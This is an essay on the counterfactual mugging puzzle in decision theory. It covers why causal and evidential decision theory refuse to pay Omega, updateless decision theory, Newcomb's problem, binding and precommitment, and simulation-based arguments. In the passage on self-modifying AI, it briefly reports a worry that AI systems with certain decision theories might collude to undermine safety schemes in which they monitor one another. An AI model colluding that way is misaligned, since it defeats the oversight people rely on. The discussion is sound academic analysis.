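# Counterfactual mugging: should you pay Omega after losing the toss?

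## What Omega asks, and why the usual theories refuse

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. It comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. An honest stranger asks you for $100 because a coin landed tails. If it had landed heads, the stranger says, you would have received $10,000, but only if you are a person who pays on tails. It is a "mugging" because you would hand over money and get nothing for it, and "counterfactual" because the only gain would have come if the coin had landed heads, which it did not.

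Paying looks absurd after you have lost the toss, but agreeing to pay would have looked like a good deal before it. Much of the argument since 2009 is about whether to judge the choice from before the toss or after it.

### The case and its conditions

The stranger is Omega, a superintelligence that predicts people's decisions and a stock character on LessWrong. Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, which you can refuse to pay. On heads it asks for nothing, predicts what you would have done on tails, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid. On tails Omega does not announce its prediction, so the story is consistent whether or not you pay, though at least one early reader thought it was not.

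Nesov adds several conditions, mostly to block easy ways out. One is that Omega is completely honest and uses no tricks of wording. Without that condition, the sensible response is to suspect a con artist. One reader pointed out in the comments that a habit of paying loses money on average if you sometimes mistake a swindler for Omega. That is a good reason for caution in ordinary life, but the puzzle assumes you accept that everything Omega has told you is true.

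You also can't precommit, that is, bind yourself in advance to an act you might later not want to perform, because Nesov has you learn of the game and the result of the toss together. Had you known of the game before the toss, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if you turn Omega down. On tails you would then pay Omega the $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

Nothing else in the world changes if you pay, and Omega will never come back. One reader thought everything depended on whether there would be more tosses. If there were, giving up $100 today would be an ordinary investment in tomorrow's chance of $10,000. Nesov replied that Omega leaves the galaxy as soon as the transaction is over.

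Everyday versions of the story tend to let such motives back in. One commenter imagined a friend, Bob, who buys you a $100 lottery ticket while you are out. Only two tickets remain, and one of them wins $10,000. Yours loses, and Bob asks for the $100. Another reader thought you plainly owe it. But your long friendship with Bob gives you another reason to pay. It is also unclear whether Bob would have withheld the winnings from someone unwilling to cover a loss, and Omega's game depends on that condition.

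On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If Omega's coin were a quantum coin, a real copy of you in another branch would be collecting $10,000, and some readers said they would pay for that copy's sake. Nesov therefore stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all branches, and tells you not to care about the rest.

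One reader objected that such a coin is not fair. Others replied that the coin only needs to be 50/50 as far as you can tell. Omega may even know the result beforehand. It could predict a toss a thousand years off and ask for the money today. Another commenter added that Omega must not have decided to offer the bet because of what it knew about the coin.

### Two calculations

A policy is a rule for what to do given each thing you might observe. Before the toss, you can compare two policies, which differ only in what you do if the coin lands tails.

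| | You pay on tails | You refuse on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Coin lands tails | −$100 | $0 |
| Average before the toss | +$4,950 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, while refusing is worth $0 however the coin lands. After the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the second gives heads a probability of zero.

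Both also treat money as utility, the measure of how much an outcome matters to you, for convenience. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explicitly do the same for their own examples in *Functional Decision Theory*. One of Nesov's readers objected that $10,000 may be worth less to a person than a hundred separate sums of $100. That is true, but at even odds paying is still the better policy as long as gaining $10,000 matters more to you than losing $100.

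With these stakes, paying is the better policy whenever the chance of heads is above 1 in 101. Omega doesn't have to be perfect either. If it predicts payers and refusers equally well, with accuracy q, a payer expects 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000. A refuser, who gets the $10,000 only when Omega wrongly predicts payment, expects 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000. Paying is therefore better when q is above 50.5 per cent.

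### Why both standard theories refuse

Philosophers mostly argue over two accounts of rational choice. In both, you weight the utility of each possible outcome of an act by a probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total, but the two accounts use different probabilities. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The dependence of outcome on act must be "causal rather than merely evidential", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* puts it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act, whether or not the act causes it. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a CDT agent asks which act causes the best outcome, while an EDT agent asks which act would be the best news to hear they took.

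Followers of either theory normally update, which means they revise their probabilities as evidence comes in, and they use the revised probabilities to choose. The probabilities you hold before taking the evidence into account are your prior. Your prior for Omega's coin is one half heads and one half tails. Omega, who never lies, reports tails, so after updating you assign probability 1 to tails and 0 to heads.

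A follower of CDT keeps the money, because handing it over would make them $100 poorer and, by stipulation, cause nothing else.

A follower of EDT also refuses, even though paying would be strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment and given you $10,000 had the coin landed heads. EDT weights outcomes by their probability given the act and everything else you know, including that the coin landed tails. The outcome in which you receive $10,000 therefore has probability zero whether you pay or not, and paying only leaves you $100 poorer.

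CDT has an additional reason to refuse, which becomes clear if Omega hides the result. Suppose Omega has already made its prediction and asks you, with the coin still covered, whether you will pay if it turns out to be tails. A follower of EDT now says yes, because agreeing is evidence that the prediction was favourable and is worth $4,950 on average. A follower of CDT still says no, because the prediction has already been made and agreeing can only add a 50 per cent chance of losing $100. Updating on tails is therefore the only obstacle to paying under EDT, while CDT also has the obstacle of the missing causal link. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory addresses the shared obstacle, updating, by choosing according to the prior.

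CDT might still recommend paying if Omega predicts your choice by running a detailed simulation of you. For all you can tell, you might be the simulation, in which case paying would cause someone to receive $10,000. Several commenters gave this as their reason to pay. Nesov answered that Omega need not simulate anyone and might predict your choice just by checking which decision theory you follow. In that case, CDT refuses to pay.

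The problem can be posed without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card, high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, under a scoring rule that makes it best for him to be honest, and Alice loses p² dollars. If Alice draws low and shows the card, p is zero and she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he knows that a hidden card is high. She would then lose a full dollar whenever she drew high, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Alice with a low card is in your position after tails, because hiding the card costs her 25 cents for the benefit of an Alice who drew high and does not exist.

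### Newcomb's problem and "winning"

The mugging derives from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The predictor has left, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes.

EDT and CDT disagree here. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. EDT assigns a value of $990,000 to taking one box, because the million is then 99 per cent likely to be there, and $11,000 to taking both. A follower of CDT reasons that nothing done now can change whether the money is in the box, and that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. That person takes both, and typically leaves with $1,000.

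In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers make the odd-looking choice and leave with a million dollars in the actual world, which you could confirm by watching them leave. Someone who pays Omega after tails gets nothing in return. If you watched only the people whose coin landed tails, you would see payers leave $100 poorer and refusers leave with the money they brought.

The difference lies partly in what you know when you choose, since the one-boxer has not seen inside the opaque box. One commenter suggested that the mugging is more like Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and that seems right for EDT. If you can see that the second box is empty, leaving the $1,000 behind is no longer evidence that you will receive anything better, so under EDT you should take it.

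Nesov ends his post by asking whether giving up the $100, for a benefit that is only counterfactual, is "an example of winning". The word comes from an earlier post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which defends one-boxing with the maxim "Rational agents should WIN." Yudkowsky criticizes people who take both boxes, leave with less money, and insist that their choice was the reasonable one. He advises looking at which agents end up with a lot of money, working out a theory of what they do, and using that theory to decide what counts as reasonable. He considers a method of reasoning that reliably loses to be only a "ritual of cognition" that should be dropped.

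In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) has a follower of EDT put a blunter version of this challenge to a follower of CDT: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene concludes that getting rich in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because that success does not generalize. Nesov's case fits that conclusion, since a follower of EDT who would refuse to pay on tails gets nothing from Omega on heads, just as a follower of CDT does.

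The maxim gives no clear answer in the mugging. Among people whose coin landed tails, refusers end up $100 ahead, but across everyone Omega might visit, heads and tails together, payers end up ahead by an average of $4,950. The question of whom to count doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky also proposed that a rational agent should never envy another person's mere choice. This test gives no clear answer either, because payers have cause to envy refusers on tails, and the reverse is true on heads.

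Nesov made the puzzle awkward deliberately, explaining in the comments that the aim was a case in which "the correct decision looks like losing". Nesov wrote that in similar puzzles you can pretend your decision controls the past and pick the best outcome, but here you have to pick the worst one on offer. The post leaves open whether you should pay, and some critics reply that refusing is the winning choice.

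### A precursor from 2007

One commenter on the post pointed to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. The commenter said that Korff "reinvents" counterfactual mugging, but going by the dates, Korff's version came before the post. In Korff's story, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives the traveller a gold coin if and only if the traveller, on meeting a beggar instead, would have given a penny.

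The reward rule is the same as Omega's. You pay in one case, and the reward comes only in the case that did not occur. Easwaran also found this odd, because a self-interested person who meets the beggar seems to have no reason to give. But the meetings happen every day, so a traveller who gives a penny this morning can hope to meet a god tomorrow. Korff remarked that if people could get food in no other way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. Nesov's deal cannot be repeated, which removes the most natural reason to give, the hope of a later reward.

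Korff had a decision rule to go with the story: plan all your future decisions now to maximize your expected utility as you see it now, then stick to the plan. A traveller who adopts the rule before setting out gives the penny. For the person Omega asks, the result depends on when "now" is. Someone who adopted the rule years ago, and meant it to cover situations nobody had yet thought of, pays the $100. Someone who adopts it only after hearing that the coin landed tails keeps the money, because the $10,000 is already out of reach.

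## Arguments for paying: choosing a policy before the toss

The main argument for paying Omega treats your choice as a choice of policy:

1. You should do what your best policy prescribes for the situation you are in.
2. Your best policy is the one with the highest expected value by your prior, which gives heads and tails an even chance.
3. By that prior, the policy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 more than the policy of refusing.

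It follows that you should hand over the $100, even though you know that the coin landed tails.

People who would keep the money can accept most of this. They can agree that paying was the better policy before the toss, and even that they would gladly have agreed to it then. But they dispute the first premise, which we can call the policy premise, because they see no reason to stick to a policy after learning that they are in the case where it loses them money. Anyone who argues for paying has to defend this premise or show that theories of choice without it go wrong in some other way.

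One reader defended paying informally in the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*. Suppose Omega is about to tell you that you would have received $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. But being that sort of person includes paying when Omega asks, or in the reader's words, "when Y turns up, you'd better bloody well do X". Another reader objected that this argument relies on an even chance that no longer exists, since Omega has already tossed the coin.

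### Yudkowsky's answer without a theory

In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (July 2009), Yudkowsky wrote that he thought you should pay Omega, but that he had no general theory that gave that answer. In timeless decision theory, his own proposal, you choose as though you were determining the output of a computation that accurate predictors and copies of you also depend on. This leads you to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but not to pay Omega, because you still update on the news that the coin landed tails.

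Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he didn't know the result of the toss, and then carry out the decision knowing the result. He lacked a formal account of how a choice made with one set of beliefs could depend on the probabilities in an earlier set. One commenter spent four hours trying to write one and failed.

### Wei Dai's program

Wei Dai, another LessWrong contributor, published *Towards a New Decision Theory* that August. Readers came to call the proposal updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai asks you to imagine that you are S, the decision algorithm of an AI. S receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y, its decision.

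Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than another output. Any program that runs S, or a logically equivalent routine, on X will also receive Y. The output of S therefore determines what happens in places that S has no causal contact with.

Dai treats the physical world as a program with S somewhere inside it. Since S may not know which program that is, it works with a list of candidates. For each possible output Y, S forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways E in which those programs might run, and it returns the output that maximizes

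Σ P_Y(E) × U(E),

where U(E) is the utility of their running in that way. At no point does S revise its probabilities in the light of X.

Dai's first example is Nesov's case, with the sides of the coin swapped. With tails restored as the side on which Omega asks for money, the program works like this:

- The AI starts with a balance of $100.
- If the coin lands tails, the program runs S on the input "tails". If S returns "give $100", the program subtracts $100.
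- If the coin lands heads, the program runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on the input "tails". If the prediction is "give $100", the program adds $10,000.

With a perfect predictor, the balances are as follows.

| | S returns "give $100" on tails | S refuses on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Balance after tails | $0 | $100 |
| Balance after heads | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | $5,050 | $100 |

The difference is again $4,950. Heads still matters to S after it receives the input "tails", because S's answer on tails fixes the payoff on heads. Dai lets S ignore a possible world only if that world never runs S on the current input and does not depend in any other way on S's output for that input. On heads, the program never runs S on "tails", but it does run a prediction of what S would return, so S has to count the payoffs on both heads and tails.

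Omega's prediction can be unreliable, since Dai requires only that returning "give $100" make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely. S has to estimate how much more likely by examining how Omega predicts, using what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine". Dai did not explain how such a subroutine would work and listed the question as an open problem.

An updateless S still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, S draws balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls: 5/10 at first, then 4/9 if the first ball was red. Ordinary updating gives the same numbers, because what S would say after one series of draws has no effect on its score after a different series. The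 two methods give different answers about Omega because the payment on heads depends on what S would do on tails.

Later that month, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of the problems left open in July. They had at least supplied a procedure that pays Omega, but Dai's procedure assumes the policy premise, so someone who doubts the premise will doubt the procedure too.

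*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, attempts to defend UDT, which it reduces to choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility without conditioning on what you have observed. The defence assumes that a machine which functions exactly as you do is in principle no different from you, and that every outcome of a random event occurs in some parallel universe. Omega's prediction on heads then amounts to another choice of yours. The mugging becomes a game in which you say yes or no without knowing how the coin landed. Saying yes costs $100 on tails and earns $10,000 on heads.

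Nearly everyone would say yes in that game. But Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of reality, so you collect the $10,000 in almost none of them.

### One answer or a whole policy

In the original version of Dai's theory, S chooses one output for the input it has received. Dai had assumed that choosing this way would lead S to follow the best overall policy, but in February 2010 found a case where it does not.

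Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy picks A or B. If the picks differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Suppose you are copy 1. If your pick implies that copy 2 picks the same letter, you both get nothing whichever letter you pick. If it implies that copy 2 picks the other letter, you both get $10 whichever letter you pick. A and B look equally good in both cases, so you may as well pick A. Copy 2 can reason in the same way and also pick A.

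In Dai's revised version, S chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks up its own number. It compares all four possible mappings and picks one of the two in which the copies' outputs differ.

The revision makes no difference to Omega's offer, because you have a choice only on tails. It can matter in the card game from *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant. Alice draws a high or low card, and she loses more money the more likely Bob thinks it is that her card is high. She can show or hide either card, so she has four policies to compare.

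| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both cards | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Show low, hide high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Hide low, show high | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show both cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |

Under three of the policies, Bob learns which card Alice has, so all three cost the same. Hiding a low card helps only if she would also hide a high one.

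Alice's best policy is the one people follow when they decline to answer a harmless question so that their silence will not give them away when a question is dangerous. They do this partly because they expect more questions. Alice plays only once, so when she holds a low card she needs some other reason to hide it, and the policy premise would provide one.

### Rewriting yourself before the toss

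A different argument for paying is based on how an agent would modify itself if it could. Suppose an AI that follows CDT can rewrite its own decision procedure, and learns today that Omega will toss the coin tomorrow and then predict whether the AI would pay. Turning itself into an agent that pays would cause Omega to predict payment, so the change has an expected value of $4,950 under CDT. An AI that follows EDT would make the same change.

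A decision theory is reflectively consistent if its followers do not want to replace it. CDT and EDT fail this test because, before the toss, their followers would want a different theory. UDT passes, at least in this case, because its followers already act on the policy they would have chosen before the toss. Yudkowsky (2010) similarly claims in *Timeless Decision Theory* that causal and evidential decision-makers, given the option, would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems.

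A commenter on Dai's post applied the same idea to whoever wrote the agent's code, proposing the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". Another reader called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The agent imagines that its creator had enough time to write a table with the best output for every possible input, and returns the entry for the input it has received. A creator who did not know how the coin would land would have entered "give $100" for tails.

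The argument from rewriting is incomplete for an agent that follows CDT, because such an agent rewrites itself only to influence predictions that Omega has yet to make. If Omega relies on a scan of the agent made last year, rewriting today cannot change the scan, so CDT gives the agent no reason to become someone who pays.

CDT and EDT recommend becoming a payer before the toss, but not after the agent hears "tails", when the change would lose it $100. The argument establishes this conflict, but concluding that you should pay now also requires giving the earlier recommendation priority, which is close to the policy premise itself.

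Several of these writers are interested in the problem because of AI. A program with access to its own code might be able to rewrite how it makes decisions, which people can seldom do, and its designers would want to know which decision theory it would end up with. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) add that because other agents can copy or inspect an AI's code, AI systems may often face accurate predictors and duplicates of themselves, which humans rarely do. They also worry that AI systems with certain decision theories might collude in safety schemes that rely on them to police one another.

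### Agents who cannot bind themselves

Philosophers have discussed a closely related question without mentioning Omega's coin. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne considered people who do badly by following standard decision theory but would do well if they could bind themselves to a plan. They concluded that such cases do not count against the theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls this claim the Binding Principle and rejects it.

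In one of the cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that she has seen them all after two minutes. She enjoys each piece, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way about every piece, she takes them all and loses Eden. If she could bind herself at the start, she would stop after some finite number.

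Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself is in a different situation, with more options. How well a rule works there does not excuse what it leads to here. The excuse would be fair if no rule could do better without binding, but some can. Meacham constructs one, cohesive decision theory, which tells you to do whatever you would have bound yourself to do. You choose the strategy s, a policy that covers every decision you might face, with the highest value of

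Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w).

Here ic(w : s) is the probability you initially gave to the possible world w on the supposition that you follow s, and iu(w) is the utility you initially gave to w.

Meacham does not discuss Nesov's case, but the rule implies that you should pay if the coin is fair by your initial probabilities and Omega's offer is as described. You don't need to have made a plan beforehand, which matters because in Nesov's case you learn of the game only after the toss.

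Some people objected to Meacham that you should act on your current probabilities, not your initial ones. Meacham replies that this objection is circular if "should" already means maximizing expected utility by your current probabilities. That seems right, but it doesn't show that you should use the initial probabilities. For that, Meacham relies on how well the rule matches our intuitions about cases. It matches them well for Eve and less well for an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to give in once there, since the rule recommends going. It also conflicts with many people's intuition in Nesov's case, which is to keep the $100.

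### Choosing a rule and ceasing to update

MacDermott and colleagues say that you need two changes to standard decision theory to act as you would have precommitted to act. You evaluate decision rules instead of single acts, and you stop conditioning on what you have observed. A follower of CDT calculates E[U | do(act), observation], the expected utility of setting the act, given the observation. The updateless version is E[U | do(rule)].

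A related argument uses a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes instead of Omega's coin. The first box holds $1,000, and a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time puts $1,000,000 in the second if it expects you to take only that box on seeing it full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both boxes whatever they see, and expect about $11,000. Someone who takes only the second box when it is full would expect $990,010, whether or not they had precommitted to doing so.

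Their distinction carries over to Omega's offer. For someone who reasons causally and faces a perfect predictor, paying compares with refusing as follows.

| | Condition on tails | Do not condition on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the act | −$100 | −$50 |
| Evaluate the rule | −$100 | +$4,950 |

The argument for paying needs two premises, that you evaluate policies instead of individual acts and that you rank those policies by your prior. If you evaluate the policy but still condition on tails, you count only the case in which it costs you money, so you refuse. If you ignore the result but evaluate the act, you also refuse, like the follower of CDT who has to answer while the coin is still covered.

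Barnett's Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, discusses Nesov's case directly and reaches the same point. Barnett calls the case "The Curious Benefactor" and changes the sums to $5 and $1,000,000. The thesis defends policy-based causal decision theory, in which you evaluate the causal effects of having a policy. A policy is something physical, such as an AI's original source code or a group of neurons, that causes both your act and any accurate prediction of it.

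Barnett finds that this theory settles the case only once you decide how to treat the coin. If you hold the coin fixed at tails, you keep the $5. If you treat it as still random, paying is worth $499,997.50 on average. Barnett treats it as random, and proposes that you never condition on anything you observed between when your policy came into being and when you act.

One worry is that a swindler could keep tossing a coin until it landed tails and only then ask for money. Barnett replies that this would be a different problem, in which the theory recommends refusing.

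Barnett also denies that you should always act as if you had made the best precommitment. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you, but registering last year would have given you a $100 discount. The best plan was to register and then join. If you can't remember whether you registered, and think the chance you did is p, then joining has an expected value of $100p − $50, so you should join only if p is at least one half. Omega's offer has no earlier step that you might have missed, because the payment on heads depends only on what you would do on tails.

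Barnett admits to knowing no compelling argument for paying in this case, and argues instead from Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in a desert, and a driver will take you home only if you will pay a reward on arrival. You cannot lie convincingly. Followers of CDT and EDT would not pay once they were home, so the driver leaves them behind. Someone who sticks to the best policy, ignoring the fact that they are already home, would pay, so the driver takes them.

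The hitchhiker who pays is alive because the driver could tell that the hitchhiker would pay. A person who pays Omega after tails has received nothing and never will. You can therefore agree with Barnett about the hitchhiker and still refuse to give Omega $100.

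## Arguments for refusing once the coin has landed

A person who refuses can agree that paying was the better policy before the toss. But they now know that the coin landed tails, so refusing costs them nothing. Objecting that refusers do badly on heads only repeats a point they already accept and consider irrelevant.

Precommitment doesn't obviously support paying, because you made no commitment and need some reason to act as though you had. In Newcomb's problem you have such a reason, because if you take one box, you turn out to have been a one-boxer all along, and you find the million. On tails, the same reasoning favours keeping the money. If you refuse, you turn out to have been a refuser all along, which is what you would hope to be after hearing "tails".

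The refuser can also appeal to a principle that the philosopher William MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you are certain what each option will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. After tails, you are certain that paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so by this principle you should refuse.

One-boxers should be careful with this principle, because in Newcomb's problem they already ignore the advice of someone who knows all the payoffs. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would know that, whatever it contained, you would be $1,000 richer if you took both boxes. However, a one-boxer hasn't seen inside the box, whereas in counterfactual mugging you know how the coin landed.

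Uncertainty about who is right might be a reason to pay. Suppose you think there is a 1 in 50 chance that $4,950 is the correct value of paying, and a 49 in 50 chance that it is −$100. Weighted by those chances, paying is worth $1 more than refusing. This may be a sensible way to decide, but it doesn't show which figure is correct.

### Future muggings and the present one

In a long exchange on LessWrong in 2019, a defender of paying replied that people do decision theory ahead of time, to guide choices they haven't yet faced, and so should judge a way of deciding by its expected value as they see it now. Before Omega has asked you for anything, heads and tails look equally likely in any mugging you might face, so a method that leads you to pay looks better than one that leads you to refuse.

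Followers of EDT could instead ask which decision method will look best by the estimates they will have when Omega asks for payment. The answer is EDT, but only because the question already uses EDT's standard. If they ask which method looks best by their present estimates, they get something like UDT.

New information often changes what you should do without creating this kind of conflict. If you set off for the shop and find it closed, you go home, but you would have agreed beforehand that you should go home if it was closed. Someone who before the toss wants to pay if the coin lands tails, and then refuses when it does, has changed their mind about the same case they had already considered.

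The critic accepted this for future muggings but said the hard case is the one you face now, where Omega arrives before you have thought about the problem, as in Nesov's story.

The defender answered that everyone comes to a decision problem with reasoning already shaped by evolution, a programmer or their own experience, and that a learner can make mistakes before finding a good method. The defender therefore allowed that someone might reasonably refuse a finite number of muggings. The critic pointed out that Nesov's Omega comes only once, so this concession sounds a lot like saying it is reasonable not to pay.

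That seems right, though the defender was not endorsing refusal in particular. The defender thought nobody can fault an agent that has had no chance to learn, whatever it does. This view makes paying reasonable too, but gives you no reason to prefer it.

Each of them also accused the other of circular reasoning. Paying does better on average, but that average includes heads, and they disagree about whether heads should still count. Leaving heads out because you know the coin landed tails assumes that you should choose by your updated probabilities. The critic admitted having no deeper argument for that assumption and treated it as most people's starting point.

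Higher stakes make it harder to follow a policy of paying. Suppose Omega would have saved your life on heads and asks for your hand on tails. The critic thought most people would be very tempted to keep the hand. The defender compared the case to a friend who would risk great harm to save your life, trusting you to do the same. You might give up a hand for that friend and think it fair, even though you had never discussed it. But in that case you would be helping a real person, and the critic replied that the comparison has no force for someone who cares only about what happens to them in the actual world.

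### When the person who pays also gains

A LessWrong contributor's 2018 distinction between "all-upside" and "mixed-upside" cases makes the objection more precise. In all-upside cases, choosing as your earlier self would have wanted is better for you in the situation you are in. One example is a version of Newcomb's problem where you can work out the predictor's guess before you choose. If you ignore what you could work out and take one box, you leave with the million. In mixed-upside cases, the gain goes to another possible self, one you no longer believe in when you choose.

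Nesov's case is mixed-upside, meaning that a policy of paying loses money on one result and makes money on the other. Whether the policy is good therefore depends entirely on the prior. On tails, a defender of paying has to justify your loss by citing probabilities you no longer hold. In an all-upside case, you can see that the policy is better for you without weighing one result against another.

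The critic eventually changed their mind and supported paying because of a symmetric version of the game, which two LessWrong contributors thought of independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks for $100 whichever way it landed. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Your policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
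|---|---|---|---|
| Pay either way | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse either way | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In this game, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, refusing on one result leaves you $100 better off whatever you would answer on the other. But someone who would refuse on both results always gets nothing, while someone who would pay on both always gets $9,900. The game is a counterexample to one reason for refusing Omega, that you never need to think about what you would have done on the other result.

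The reply is that in the symmetric game you pay to benefit yourself. You would reason in much the same way whether you heard "heads" or "tails", so your paying is good evidence that you would have paid on the other result too, and that you will actually receive $10,000. EDT can recommend paying on those grounds, much as it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's original game, you won't receive any money after losing the toss. The critic conceded that you can consistently pay in the symmetric game and refuse in the original.

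The critic then proposed changing the sums so that Omega asks for $100 on heads and $200 on tails. You can then no longer assume that you would give the same answer both times. If your two answers are independent, refusing saves you $100 on heads and $200 on tails, but reasoning this way leaves you with nothing. Paying in both cases would have left you with $9,900 on heads or $9,800 on tails.

This is a real drawback of choosing act by act with updated probabilities, and a good argument for evaluating whole policies. It doesn't show that you should rank policies by your prior probabilities. You could adopt a policy whenever it leaves you better off on every result, and otherwise go by what you know. The critic thought making an exception for such cases would be an "unprincipled fudge", but the rule at least has a rationale, since a policy that is better on every result is better whatever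 odds you give those results. Under that rule you pay in the symmetric game and refuse in Nesov's.

### What could move someone who has already lost

*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, a 2023 LessWrong post, gives reasons for someone who doesn't already follow UDT to act as it recommends. Three of these reasons start from whatever decision theory you now hold, but only some of them apply to a person "born into" the problem, who had no chance to prepare.

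One option is to make a general commitment, as early as you can, to act in whatever way you would have wanted to commit to beforehand. This covers muggings you had never heard of when you committed, but gives you no reason to pay if Omega asks before you have done so. Your original decision theory still matters if Omega made its prediction before you committed. In that case, a former follower of CDT refuses, as with last year's scan, but a former follower of EDT can still pay, because the commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

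You might instead care about the branch where the coin landed heads, perhaps because you think that branch exists. This can give someone born into the problem a reason to pay, provided they follow EDT or something like it. At Nesov's stakes, and with a fair coin, they need to care only slightly more than one hundredth as much about the heads branch as about their own.

But a person who doesn't care what happens on heads seems to be making no mistake. *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* describes how to express this indifference as a utility function. You keep the prior but assign the same utility to every outcome on heads. In Nesov's game, you then choose exactly as if you had updated on tails. SUDT's defence of paying therefore needs an argument for using your ordinary utilities, which still count money won on heads.

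### Suspecting that you are the simulation

The remaining answer, which several of Nesov's readers also gave, is that you might be Omega's simulation. This answer can appeal to people who don't care about unreal branches. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are the simulation, paying is worth $4,950 on average, even under CDT and even if you had never heard of Omega.

*Disentangling four motivations* points out that this reasoning implicitly drops the assumption that Omega is honest, since Omega tells the simulated you that the coin landed tails when it did not. A rough, low-compute simulation of a complicated agent also might not answer as the agent would. Omega could even simulate a version of you with different goals. If you want paperclips and your simulated counterpart wants staplers, neither of you has any reason to enrich the other. This difference in goals is a problem mainly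 for CDT.

A variant with worse stakes reveals a problem with the arithmetic. Omega asks for $101 on tails, pays only $100 on heads, and runs two simulations of you to make its prediction. You can't tell which of the three you are, so you might give a probability of 2/3 to being simulated. Paying then seems to be worth

(2/3 × $100) − (1/3 × $101) = $33.

But anyone who plays this game repeatedly loses 50 cents a round on average, because heads brings in $100 and tails costs $101.

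The calculation counts the $100 twice. The real you receives it once, and only if both simulations pay, yet each simulation takes credit for the full amount. If each takes credit for $50 instead, paying is worth about −33 cents and you refuse. A supporter of the simulation argument accepted that some such correction was necessary. But the correction works by making the answer agree with the policy's value before the toss, so the argument no longer looks like an independent reason to pay.

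Another variant adds a friend, Bill, who has no money and no influence on Omega. Omega predicts your choice without simulating you, but whenever the coin lands heads, Bill creates a simulation of you that seems to hear Omega ask for $100. The supporter said you should not pay just because you might be Bill's simulation, since what that simulation does has no effect on Omega. The critic replied that with a perfect predictor, if you are the simulation and you pay, you can be certain that the real you gets the prize. If that certainty is enough, then Bill can give you a reason to pay Omega just by simulating you.

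A commenter on Elias Schmied's post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* raised a more general form of this suspicion, suggesting that you might be a computation that falsely believes it has lost, even when a mathematical fact decides the toss.

A July 2026 post connects Nesov's game with an older LessWrong puzzle, Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, by making the result of the toss less than certain. Ten identical copies of you share a bank account. Omega gives a green marble to nine of them if the coin lands tails, but to only one if it lands heads. It then offers those with a marble a single deal, under which the shared account loses $1 if the coin landed tails and gains $5 if it landed heads.

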